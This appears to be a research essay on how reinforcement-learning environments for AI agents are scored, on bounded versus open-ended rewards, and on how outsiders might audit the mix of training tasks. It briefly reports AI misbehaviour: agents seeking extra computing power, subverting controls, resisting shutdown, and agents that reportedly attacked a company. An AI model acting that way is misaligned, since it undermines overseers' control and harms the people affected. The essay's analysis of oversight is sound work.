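If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *G* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The table gives this probability for three group sizes, the largest of which Hu and colleagues used.

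| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

A model is less likely to complete a longer task because it has to get through more stages. If it gets through each stage 60% of the time, it completes a six-stage task in 4.7% of attempts and a twelve-stage task in 0.2%. With attempts in groups of eight, 68% of groups on the six-stage task and 98% on the twelve-stage task are wasted because every attempt fails. The median TEV-GYM task has six stages.

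An average success rate also understates the waste, because success is unevenly spread. If a model solves half its tasks 10% of the time and the other half never, its average is 5%, but all eight attempts fail in 72% of its groups of eight, compared with 66% if it solved every task 5% of the time. Before training, the larger of Hu and colleagues' two Qwen models solved only 3.2% of the tasks on a single attempt.

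Trainers can discard such groups and sample other tasks, but only after running the attempts. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparison runs, which used checkers that a model had written without seeing the answers, the trainer discarded 88% of its groups. Discarding a group of eight 15-minute attempts wastes two agent-hours, and discarding eight six-hour attempts wastes 48. This is a practical reason for the minimum success rates that environment buyers ask for.

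Even a group of eight with one success gives all seven failures the same negative push, however close each came to finishing.

### Partial credit that keeps the finish line

Hu and colleagues address this by building each task backwards from its answer. One of their tasks is to repair a shop's sales database:

1. A program generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and sales.
2. It writes these records out as ordinary files.
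3. It damages the files in ways that it records, for example by duplicating some entries and deleting others.
4. The agent receives the damaged files and has to build a clean database from them.

The program still has the undamaged records, so it can check the agent's work after every turn as well as at the end. It divides the job into parts, such as the customer table, the sales table and the totals. Each part *v* has a weight *w* and a score *c* between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Overall progress is

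*Φ = Σ wᵥ × cᵥ*

The score for a part can't exceed the lowest score among the parts it depends on, so correct-looking totals calculated from a wrong sales table earn nothing. The reward for the whole attempt is

*R = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ*

If four attempts all fail but end with progress of 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90, pass/fail scoring gives each a GRPO advantage of zero. With partial credit, the same formula gives −1.26, −0.64, +0.64 and +1.26, so the model learns to favour the attempts that got further. Hu and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the sales task, with both an untrained and a trained model. None of the 192 attempts passed, but progress varied within all 24 groups of eight, so there were still differences to learn from.

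The reward can't exceed 1.25, and an agent that reaches it gains nothing by continuing, so the task is as bounded as it was under the pass mark. Making the task larger doesn't change that limit. In tasks that come in three sizes, the median input rises from 17 files and 51 kilobytes to 28 files and 586 kilobytes, while the stages stay the same.

A poorly designed progress reward can affect when an agent stops. During training, the team credits each turn with the change in Φ, the measure of progress. These changes add up to the final value of Φ, so an agent can't earn extra by damaging a table and then repairing it. When the team tried rewarding each turn for the progress already made, more attempts ran out of context before the agent submitted anything.

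Partial credit can also give a higher average reward to a model that completes fewer tasks. Suppose one model passes 10% of the time and comes very close whenever it fails. Its average reward is about 0.35 (0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25). Another model passes 20% of the time but makes no progress when it fails, so its average is only 0.25. Hu and colleagues calculate that this can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

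### Modest gains, and an optimization task with an answer key

Limited evidence suggests that the method works. Hu and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 18 computing and math tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Given five attempts per task, the model solved three tasks at least once before training and five after. GPT-6 Astra also solved five, so Hu and colleagues say the two models match, but Astra's average score was 0.62 and the trained model's was 0.40.

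In a comparison using a smaller model, the average score was 0.25 before training. It stayed at 0.25 after RL with a pass mark and rose to 0.29 after RL with progress rewards. There were only 18 test tasks, so a difference that small could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Individual attempts show what the training may have changed. On a route-planning task, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model had part of a working solver but kept refining its methods and never wrote the required file. On an algebra task, it had the right list of answers and spent its remaining turns checking them. The trained model handed in correct work on both. Hu and colleagues picked these examples from tasks where training helped, so they don't show how common the problem was. They do show that a model can keep working on a bounded task after further work has stopped helping, and that RL on bounded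 tasks can plausibly teach it to finish.

The method only works on tasks with a known answer, which rules out open-ended work. Hu and colleagues excluded GPU kernels and open-ended requests to "improve this" when choosing which kinds of task to build.

Some of their bounded tasks sound open-ended. In one, the agent has to cut a company's cloud computing bill, using an inventory of 430 machines, databases and storage units and a screenshot of a billing page. The instructions give fixed rules, such as moving a lightly used machine down one size, and these rules produce exactly 148 recommendations that save $16,395.02 a month. The grader compares the agent's list with those 148 and gives full marks for savings figures within 20% of the reference. An agent that found another $5,000 in savings by a method the rules don't cover would get no credit for it and could lose points. A reader who saw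 the task described without its grader could easily classify it as open-ended optimization, because a company can nearly always save a little more.

### Six hours to reproduce a paper

KLong is closer to what people usually mean by a long task. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results, without access to the original code. A judge model scores the work against a tree of criteria. To produce enough tasks, Liu and colleagues collected papers from three major conferences and had an agent write the criteria from each paper and its official code. Work that satisfies every criterion presumably gets the maximum score, so the task is bounded.

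Liu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate recorded attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each attempt was too long for the model to process at once, so they cut it into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the part where the agent reads the paper. Afterwards the model worked for an average of 733 turns per paper instead of 115, and for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then used RL. They considered it infeasible to run every attempt to completion, so they stopped attempts after two hours, and later raised the limit to four hours and then six. The scores below are from PaperBench, a test made up of 20 papers.

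| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training on long sessions | 38.63 |
| After imitation | 55.92 |
| After RL with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After RL with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After RL with a 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation added 17.3 points and RL another 6.7. Liu and colleagues credit the later gains to the longer limits, which is plausible, but each new stage also gave the model more training. A run with the same computing power and a two-hour limit throughout would show how much the longer limits contributed.

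The rubric avoids most of the waste that a pass mark causes, because KLong's advantage is the judge's score minus the group average. Two unfinished attempts that score 30 and 50 therefore get −10 and +10. The time limit determines which habits training reinforces. Suppose one agent writes a rough version quickly and has 40 points after two hours, while another prepares careful experiments and has 20 points by then but would reach 70 after ten hours. With a two-hour limit, training reinforces the first agent's approach. A longer limit gives careful preparation more chance to raise the score.

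Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's software so that it couldn't use the command for ending the task "at an early stage". This is another way to make an agent persist, independent of whether the score has a ceiling.

KLong's scoring is weaker than TEV-GYM's, where a program checks everything. To save money, Liu and colleagues trained KLong with a different judge from the one PaperBench uses. On three other models, this judge and its machine-written criteria gave higher scores (60.7 instead of 52.3 for GPT-5) but ranked the models in the same order. But because KLong wasn't trained with PaperBench's official judge, its gains on the test don't come from learning that judge's quirks.

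Time is probably the main reason such training is uncommon. If a trainer waits for each round of attempts to finish before updating the model, four days are enough for 16 rounds of six-hour attempts or 384 rounds of 15-minute ones. Running more attempts at once makes each round more informative but not shorter.

### Learning persistence by imitation

TerminalHorizon and WorkForge avoid this cost, because the model learns from recorded attempts and doesn't need many fresh ones at every step.

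Zou and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba or the University of Science and Technology of China, were concerned that generated tasks often come with files that already include work the agent is meant to do. If the task is to write a core function but the files already contain it, the agent may only have to change one number. Their system has an independent agent attempt each draft task, compares what that agent did with the work the task was supposed to require, and rebuilds the task if the supplied material made some of that work unnecessary.

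The system then lengthens the tasks it has accepted by adding requirements that the existing solution can't meet and that depend on earlier results. For example, an agent that has repaired a data pipeline might then have to use the pipeline's output to diagnose a second fault. Each extended task gets its own reference solution and new checks, so it is still bounded.

A DeepSeek model attempted each of the 1,535 tasks twice, and 2,852 attempts remained after filtering. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate these attempts and report a gain of 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

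Zou and colleagues then tested the trained model on several research projects of a kind they call recursive self-improvement, with 12 hours for each. They report that it kept experimenting after it had a first solution, used the results to refine its methods, and included the improvements in what it delivered. In the training they describe, the model imitated another model's work on tasks with completion checks and was never rewarded for raising a score as far as possible. A few case studies can't show how much of the persistence came from that training, since the original Qwen model may already have had some of it. But they do make it harder to argue that a model which keeps improving its results for hours must have been trained with open-ended rewards.

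WorkForge also trains by imitation, but in one experiment it used scores to choose which attempts the model would imitate. Tasks have an average of 22 criteria, some checked by a program and others graded by a judge model. The program's score is the share of its checks that the work passes, and the judge's score is its average mark out of 10, divided by 10. The developers selected three sets of 1,000 attempts from the same tasks, each time requiring a score of at least 0.7. The model trained on attempts selected by the average of the two scores got 22.1 on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 15.6 for the judge's score alone and 14.9 for the program's.

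Once an attempt clears such a threshold, its exact score no longer matters. If a developer trained a model on every attempt at running a simulated shop that made more than $3,000, the model would learn equally from an attempt that made $3,100 and one that made $9,000, even though the final balance has no ceiling.

### Speed, training steps and accuracy as rewards

Optimizing GPU kernels is the clearest published case of RL on an uncapped score. CUDA Agent reports that the model did much worse when rewarded for raw speed-up than with a capped reward, and attributes this partly to outliers.

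The way GRPO calculates advantages shows how outliers can do such damage. Suppose four correct kernels reach speed-ups of 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 10x. The average is 3.4x, and the advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73. Training strongly reinforces whatever produced the 10x kernel, which may have been a flaw in the timing. It discourages the other three almost equally, so the model learns almost nothing about why 1.3x is better than 1.1x. If the 10x kernel is a real discovery, though, the strong reinforcement is useful.

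**Faster training of a small model.** A natural reward for speeding up training would be the number of training steps in the existing record divided by the number in the new one. Cutting the NanoGPT record from 3,030 steps to 2,890 would give a reward of 1.05. OpenAI and Anthropic have described using scores of this kind only to test models. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect offered a bounty for a speedrunning environment. The bounty shows demand for a version that others could train on, but not that anyone has trained a model on one.

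The cost would be high for the same reason as in KLong, and improvements would be harder to measure. Two runs of identical training code can need slightly different numbers of steps because of their random starting points. If the record falls by 1% and chance can also move the result by 1%, the grader has to repeat each run several times to tell an improvement from luck.

In machine-learning competitions, participants build a model to predict something, such as which species of bird is in a recording, and the organizers rank them by accuracy or error. Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, but on most real problems nobody reaches it, and a slightly better entry is nearly always possible. MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past contests on the website Kaggle, also awards medals based on where an entry would have placed on the original leaderboard. A developer could therefore train on the same contest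 with either an open-ended reward (the raw score) or a bounded one (the same reward for any medal).

Liu and colleagues trained KLong to reproduce papers and used MLE-bench, whose competitions have open-ended scores, only for testing. After RL, KLong beat the median human entry in six of 22 competitions. The earlier version, trained only by imitation, did so in five and won a bronze medal in one competition where the later version won no medal. These results are at most weak evidence that practice at reproducing papers helps with competitions. Hu and colleagues took some of their ideas for training tasks from 82 of the benchmark's competitions, but they designed new tasks with known answers and trained on those instead of the competitions.

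### Better programs from an unchanged model

AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs, starts with a program and a grader that measures how good the program is. Gemini models suggest changes, the software runs each changed version, and the best versions become starting points for further suggestions. The score can keep rising as long as the search continues, but this is not training on an uncapped score because the search itself does not change the models' weights.

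Suppose a search tries 500 changes and cuts a program's running time from 12 seconds to 3. If the user then starts on an unrelated program, the model's first suggestion is no better than it was before the search. Successful RL on many programs, by contrast, would improve the model's first suggestions on new programs too.

| Use of an uncapped score | Example | What the score changes |
|---|---|---|
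| Training | CUDA Agent's run on raw speed-up | The model's weights |
| Evaluation | OpenAI's model on the NanoGPT speedrun | Nothing; it measures a finished model |
| Search | AlphaEvolve | The program being improved |

Alignment researchers' worry about open-ended objectives applies to all three in different ways. An agent that spends 12 hours raising a score may have reason to seek more computing power during that time, whether or not its weights change. Only training could make this a habit that the model carries into other work.

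A developer can also use an open-ended search for training, either by saving the best steps and training a model to imitate them or by updating the model's weights while the search runs. A report that a company ran such a search is therefore not enough to tell whether the results were used to train a later model.

### Trading profit, as a vendor describes it

At least one company now advertises its training environments as ones that models can't exhaust. On its home page, *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, the Y Combinator-backed start-up E.env offers environments built from real market data, in which agents research trading strategies and make decisions. An illustration there follows one decision over 96 hours. The company calls markets "non-saturating" because successful trading makes them more efficient, so strategies that used to work stop working.

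These claims come from a seller. Its page invites customers to join a waiting list, gives no formula for the reward, and reports no model trained in the environments. The page is evidence that the seller expects demand for such tasks, but not that any developer has bought them.

"Non-saturating" also describes difficulty, which is separate from whether a score has a ceiling. A task that gives a reward of 1 for beating the market by five percentage points and 0 otherwise could stay hard for years and still be bounded. A task whose reward is proportional to profit would be open-ended even if profit were easy to make.

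The argument that markets adapt applies best to live trading. If an environment replays recorded prices, an agent's success doesn't make those prices more efficient, and a model trained on the same months often enough could learn what happened in them. It may already have learned this from news articles in its pre-training data. New data would help, but it becomes available only as fast as the market produces it.

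Luck also makes it hard to tell which strategy is better. Suppose one strategy earns 1% more than another on average, while chance moves each result by about 10%. In a single pair of attempts, the better strategy earns more only about 53% of the time. A trainer would need around 800 attempts with each to be reasonably confident which one was better. GRPO doesn't correct for this, because it divides by the spread of the group's scores whether that spread came from skill or chance. Comparing attempts on the same stretch of prices would remove some of the luck but would also make those prices easier to memorize.

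## What an outsider can check

Developers' own accounts mostly leave out what share of training each kind of task made up, so an outsider has to look elsewhere. The finished model is an obvious place to start, since training on huge numbers of math problems ought to leave some trace in it.

### Letting a model write about anything

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If the text suggests no topic, the continuation may reflect what the model was trained on most. Kwon and Zou (2026) tested 16 open-weight models this way, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They used 36 openings, some of them phrases such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." and others only punctuation. They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, because with it the models often just asked what the user wanted.

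Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Kwon and Zou cut off passages that had degenerated into repetition, then had a language model label the topic of each text. A second model rated how advanced the programming and math texts were.

| Model family | Texts about programming or math | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 35.7% |
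| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Under 19.9% | 27.6% |

The gpt-oss models wrote mostly about algorithms when they wrote about programming, and one published sample looks like an attempt at a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad. This fits Barber and Denain's account of OpenAI's early RL, but it doesn't mean math and coding problems made up 51.7% of the RL tasks.

Before RL began, OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models had already been pre-trained on data that focused on science, technology, engineering, math, coding and general knowledge, according to the company's *gpt-oss* page. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI also used large-scale distillation. A sample of the finished model's writing shows the combined effects of all these stages.

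Openings that look neutral can also skew the sample. Suppose 20% of a model's training texts are math solutions and 80% are records of office tasks, and the model reproduces them perfectly. If "Let's break this down." begins 10% of the math solutions but only 1% of the office records, 71% of the texts the model writes from that opening will be math solutions. Kwon and Zou reduced this problem by using many openings, and their main results held when they split the openings at random, but the topics still varied with the style of the opening.

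Repetition can also distort the shares. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, describes generating coding problems by giving gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model prompts as short as "Write a function". This produced many duplicates, which Nvidia filtered out by comparing short titles. If a model repeatedly generates the same few problems, a count of its texts overstates those problems' share of its training.

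Agent tasks are especially likely to be missing from a sample like Kwon and Zou's. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web, run Python and call functions that developers supply. A record of that work would normally start with an instruction and a description of the tools, but Kwon and Zou's openings contain neither. Their 4,096-token limit would also cut off most long attempts near the beginning.

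The topics a model writes about could be a misleading guide to the tasks it was trained on. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, a larger share than any other model family, and their most common programming topic was Fortran, a language from the 1950s. Nothing in DeepSeek's published list of agent tasks suggests that it ran RL on religious tasks.

Even a perfect record of topics wouldn't show how the tasks were graded. A text about making a program faster looks the same whether training stopped rewarding improvement at 2x or rewarded every further gain. The method also works best on open-weight models. Kwon and Zou left out models available only through a company's online service, including the ones people most want to know about, because the company may add hidden instructions or alter the output.

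### What test scores can and can't reveal

Test scores are also available for closed models, but they are weaker evidence about training tasks. Xiaomi's results with coding suggest that training on one kind of work can improve performance on another, so an outsider who sees a good spreadsheet score can't tell whether the developer trained on spreadsheets, code or both.

The topics a model favours don't predict its scores either. Kwon and Zou found that gpt-oss wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any model family, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

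Outsiders can sometimes reasonably infer from test scores that a developer trained a model on a particular kind of task. Suppose a developer releases two models built on the same base model, and the second scores 30 points higher on one spreadsheet test but only two points higher on similar tests. Targeted practice is a good explanation, though the test's answers could also have leaked into the training data. In either case, an outsider still couldn't tell from the scores whether the practice tasks had a maximum score.

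The same problem affects safety tests. John Steidley is chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist shutdown. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, he argues that only access to training data can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on such a test. A model that stops when told to may have learned a general habit of stopping, or may have practised that particular test.

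### Disclosure laws are mostly about other things

If a law required each developer to publish a list of its RL environments, outsiders could check what tasks it trained its agents on. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline" for that summary.

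The template sorts data mainly by where it came from. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* lists categories that include data from a company's own users and synthetic data from other models, such as AI feedback through RL. A research report graded by a judge model might therefore count as synthetic data, while a bug fix graded by unit tests might not, because no other model's output is involved. Tasks written by hired experts could fall under "other sources", which covers datasets that people label for the developer. None of these categories separates bounded tasks from open-ended ones.

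This is understandable given the summary's purpose. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template is meant to help developers meet their disclosure duty and to support enforcement. The rights in question are mainly copyright and data protection. A publisher wants to know whether a developer copied its books, and the scoring rule of a simulated shop doesn't help it find out.

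The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a separate documentation form, most of which goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request rather than to the public. The AI Act requires the underlying technical documentation to cover training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for. A regulator could cite this requirement when asking about rewards, but a developer could plausibly answer with a paragraph about RL on coding and office work, like those already in its system cards.

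California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under SB 53 and EU law, describes how the company assesses and reduces such risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's law. A developer could comply with either state's law without publishing a list of its training environments. An incident report might describe the task an agent was working on at the time, but it would cover only that task.

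Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework would need to see the mix of training tasks only if the framework mentions that mix.

Lawsuits are a less predictable source of evidence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to produce training records. But courts often seal trade secrets, so the public might still not see the records.

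### Low scores for transparency about data

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured how much developers disclose voluntarily. In the December 2025 edition of their index, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41.

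Part of the fall may be due to changes to the index. Its researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that didn't agree, and the researchers gathered the information on it themselves.

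Companies did poorly on both groups of indicators about training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training data, computing power, and how people use the models. xAI scored 14 out of 100 overall and tied for last place.

These scores poorly reflect how much each developer has disclosed about agent training. IBM scored 95 and DeepSeek only 32, but DeepSeek published the itemized list of 85,267 agent tasks that same month, which is more than any closed developer has released. The index's earlier data indicators covered topics such as copyright, licences and personal information, which a developer can document thoroughly without giving any RL figures.

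### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about as much access as employees. Such an evaluator could look up the mix of training tasks directly, but it is unclear whether anyone has been assigned to do this, given the records and allowed to publish the result.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The choice also raised doubts about independence, because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter,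 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of things like customer data and certain details of model architecture. The reported terms do not clearly forbid METR from publishing the share of training tasks that have a maximum score, although Anthropic describes training information as commercially sensitive.

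OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table covers both companies' programmes.

| Evaluator | Developer | Records the evaluator may see | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Anthropic | Details unsettled in September | How do models and safeguards perform? |
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | What are the risks, and does the company manage them? |
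| METR | OpenAI | Model versions, training attempts and monitoring records from its largest RL run | Did the model misbehave in ways OpenAI missed? |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Relevant code and datasets, and RL results with rewards | Does training encourage models to undermine oversight? |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Alignment tests and related data | Are the tests any good? |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internals of models and training runs | Can its tools help find and fix problems? |

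None of these assignments is to measure the mix of tasks, though Apollo Research's probably comes closest. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of the team's four topics is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls. To answer that, Apollo has to look at what the graders reward, but it could find a bad incentive in one environment without counting the others.

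METR could more easily estimate the proportions of bounded and open-ended tasks through its work at OpenAI, since it may sample attempts from the company's largest RL run. It would also need to know how each attempt was graded, but the published description of its access doesn't mention rewards, unlike the description of Apollo's.

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had offered. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information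 merely because it is unfavourable.

The rules on publication matter as much as those on access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but it can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an engineer mentioned that a tenth of the tasks had no maximum score, Apollo would need confirmation or its own count before publishing the figure. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

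Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them over information shared with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give current employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

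Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. To classify training tasks, someone has to read the code for thousands of environments, but this should be easier than working out why agents attacked a company, since a grader's code either sets a maximum score or doesn't.

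By early December, the new access had not produced a public breakdown of either company's training tasks. By November 5, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring system, but no title on its list concerns the mix of training tasks. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

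### Why developers keep the mix secret

Competition is the reason with the most evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

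Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property. The mix of training tasks is a clear example, because both rivals and regulators would want to know if a developer spent a third of its RL on automated AI research.

Anthropic also says that publishing some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. This concern applies strongly to individual tasks, because a cybersecurity environment might contain a working attack, and a published grader would show people how to train a model to carry it out. It applies much less to a statement that 4% of training used cybersecurity tasks.

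Developers could also reasonably worry about contaminating their tests. If a company publishes a task that it uses for evaluation, the solution may end up on the web and then in the training data of later models. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that Nvidia guarded against contamination by comparing its synthetic coding problems with four public benchmarks and removing exact matches and anything that scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity. Publishing the proportions would not contaminate tests, because they contain no questions or answers.

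Of these reasons, only competition seriously counts against publishing proportions. DeepSeek and Xiaomi released task counts while competing with larger companies, so competition can't always rule out publishing. But DeepSeek left the table out of its 2026 reports, and a company with a lead may have more to lose. A developer could reduce the competitive harm by rounding its figures, publishing them six months late or giving them only to an evaluator who can report on their significance.

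### Figures that would settle it

Four breakdowns would answer most of the question without exposing a single task:

| Breakdown | Possible categories |
|---|---|
| Domain | Code, math, search, office work, AI research, other |
| Grader | Program, model with a rubric, other model judgment, people |
| Ceiling | Maximum score, no maximum score |
| Length of attempts | Under 10 minutes, 10 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 8 hours, longer |

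The developer should weight each share by the computing power used on attempts that updated the model, since a count of tasks doesn't account for their length or for the attempts the trainer discarded.

Separate totals would still hide something important. Suppose 12% of the computing power went to tasks with no maximum score and 26% to attempts longer than an hour. The long tasks might include all the open-ended ones or none of them. A table that combines the two properties removes the ambiguity, as in this invented example:

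| | Up to 1 hour | Over 1 hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 70% | 18% | 88% |
| No maximum score | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Total | 74% | 26% | 100% |

Here two thirds of the open-ended training involves long attempts, which is the combination that most concerns alignment researchers.

The figures would need a few definitions to be hard to game. A developer could set a maximum score so high that no attempt reaches it and then report the task as bounded, so it should also give the share of attempts that earned that maximum. A developer that trained specialist models and had a general model learn from them, as DeepSeek did, should give the figures for each specialist and say how much weight each one had in the final model.

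An embedded evaluator could check the result by drawing 400 attempts at random, weighted by the computing power each used, and looking up the grader for each one. If 12% of training actually had no maximum score, roughly 95 out of 100 such samples would give a figure between about 9% and 15%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a developer that trains mostly on bounded tasks from one that doesn't, provided the evaluator chooses the sample and the developer hasn't removed anything from the records beforehand.
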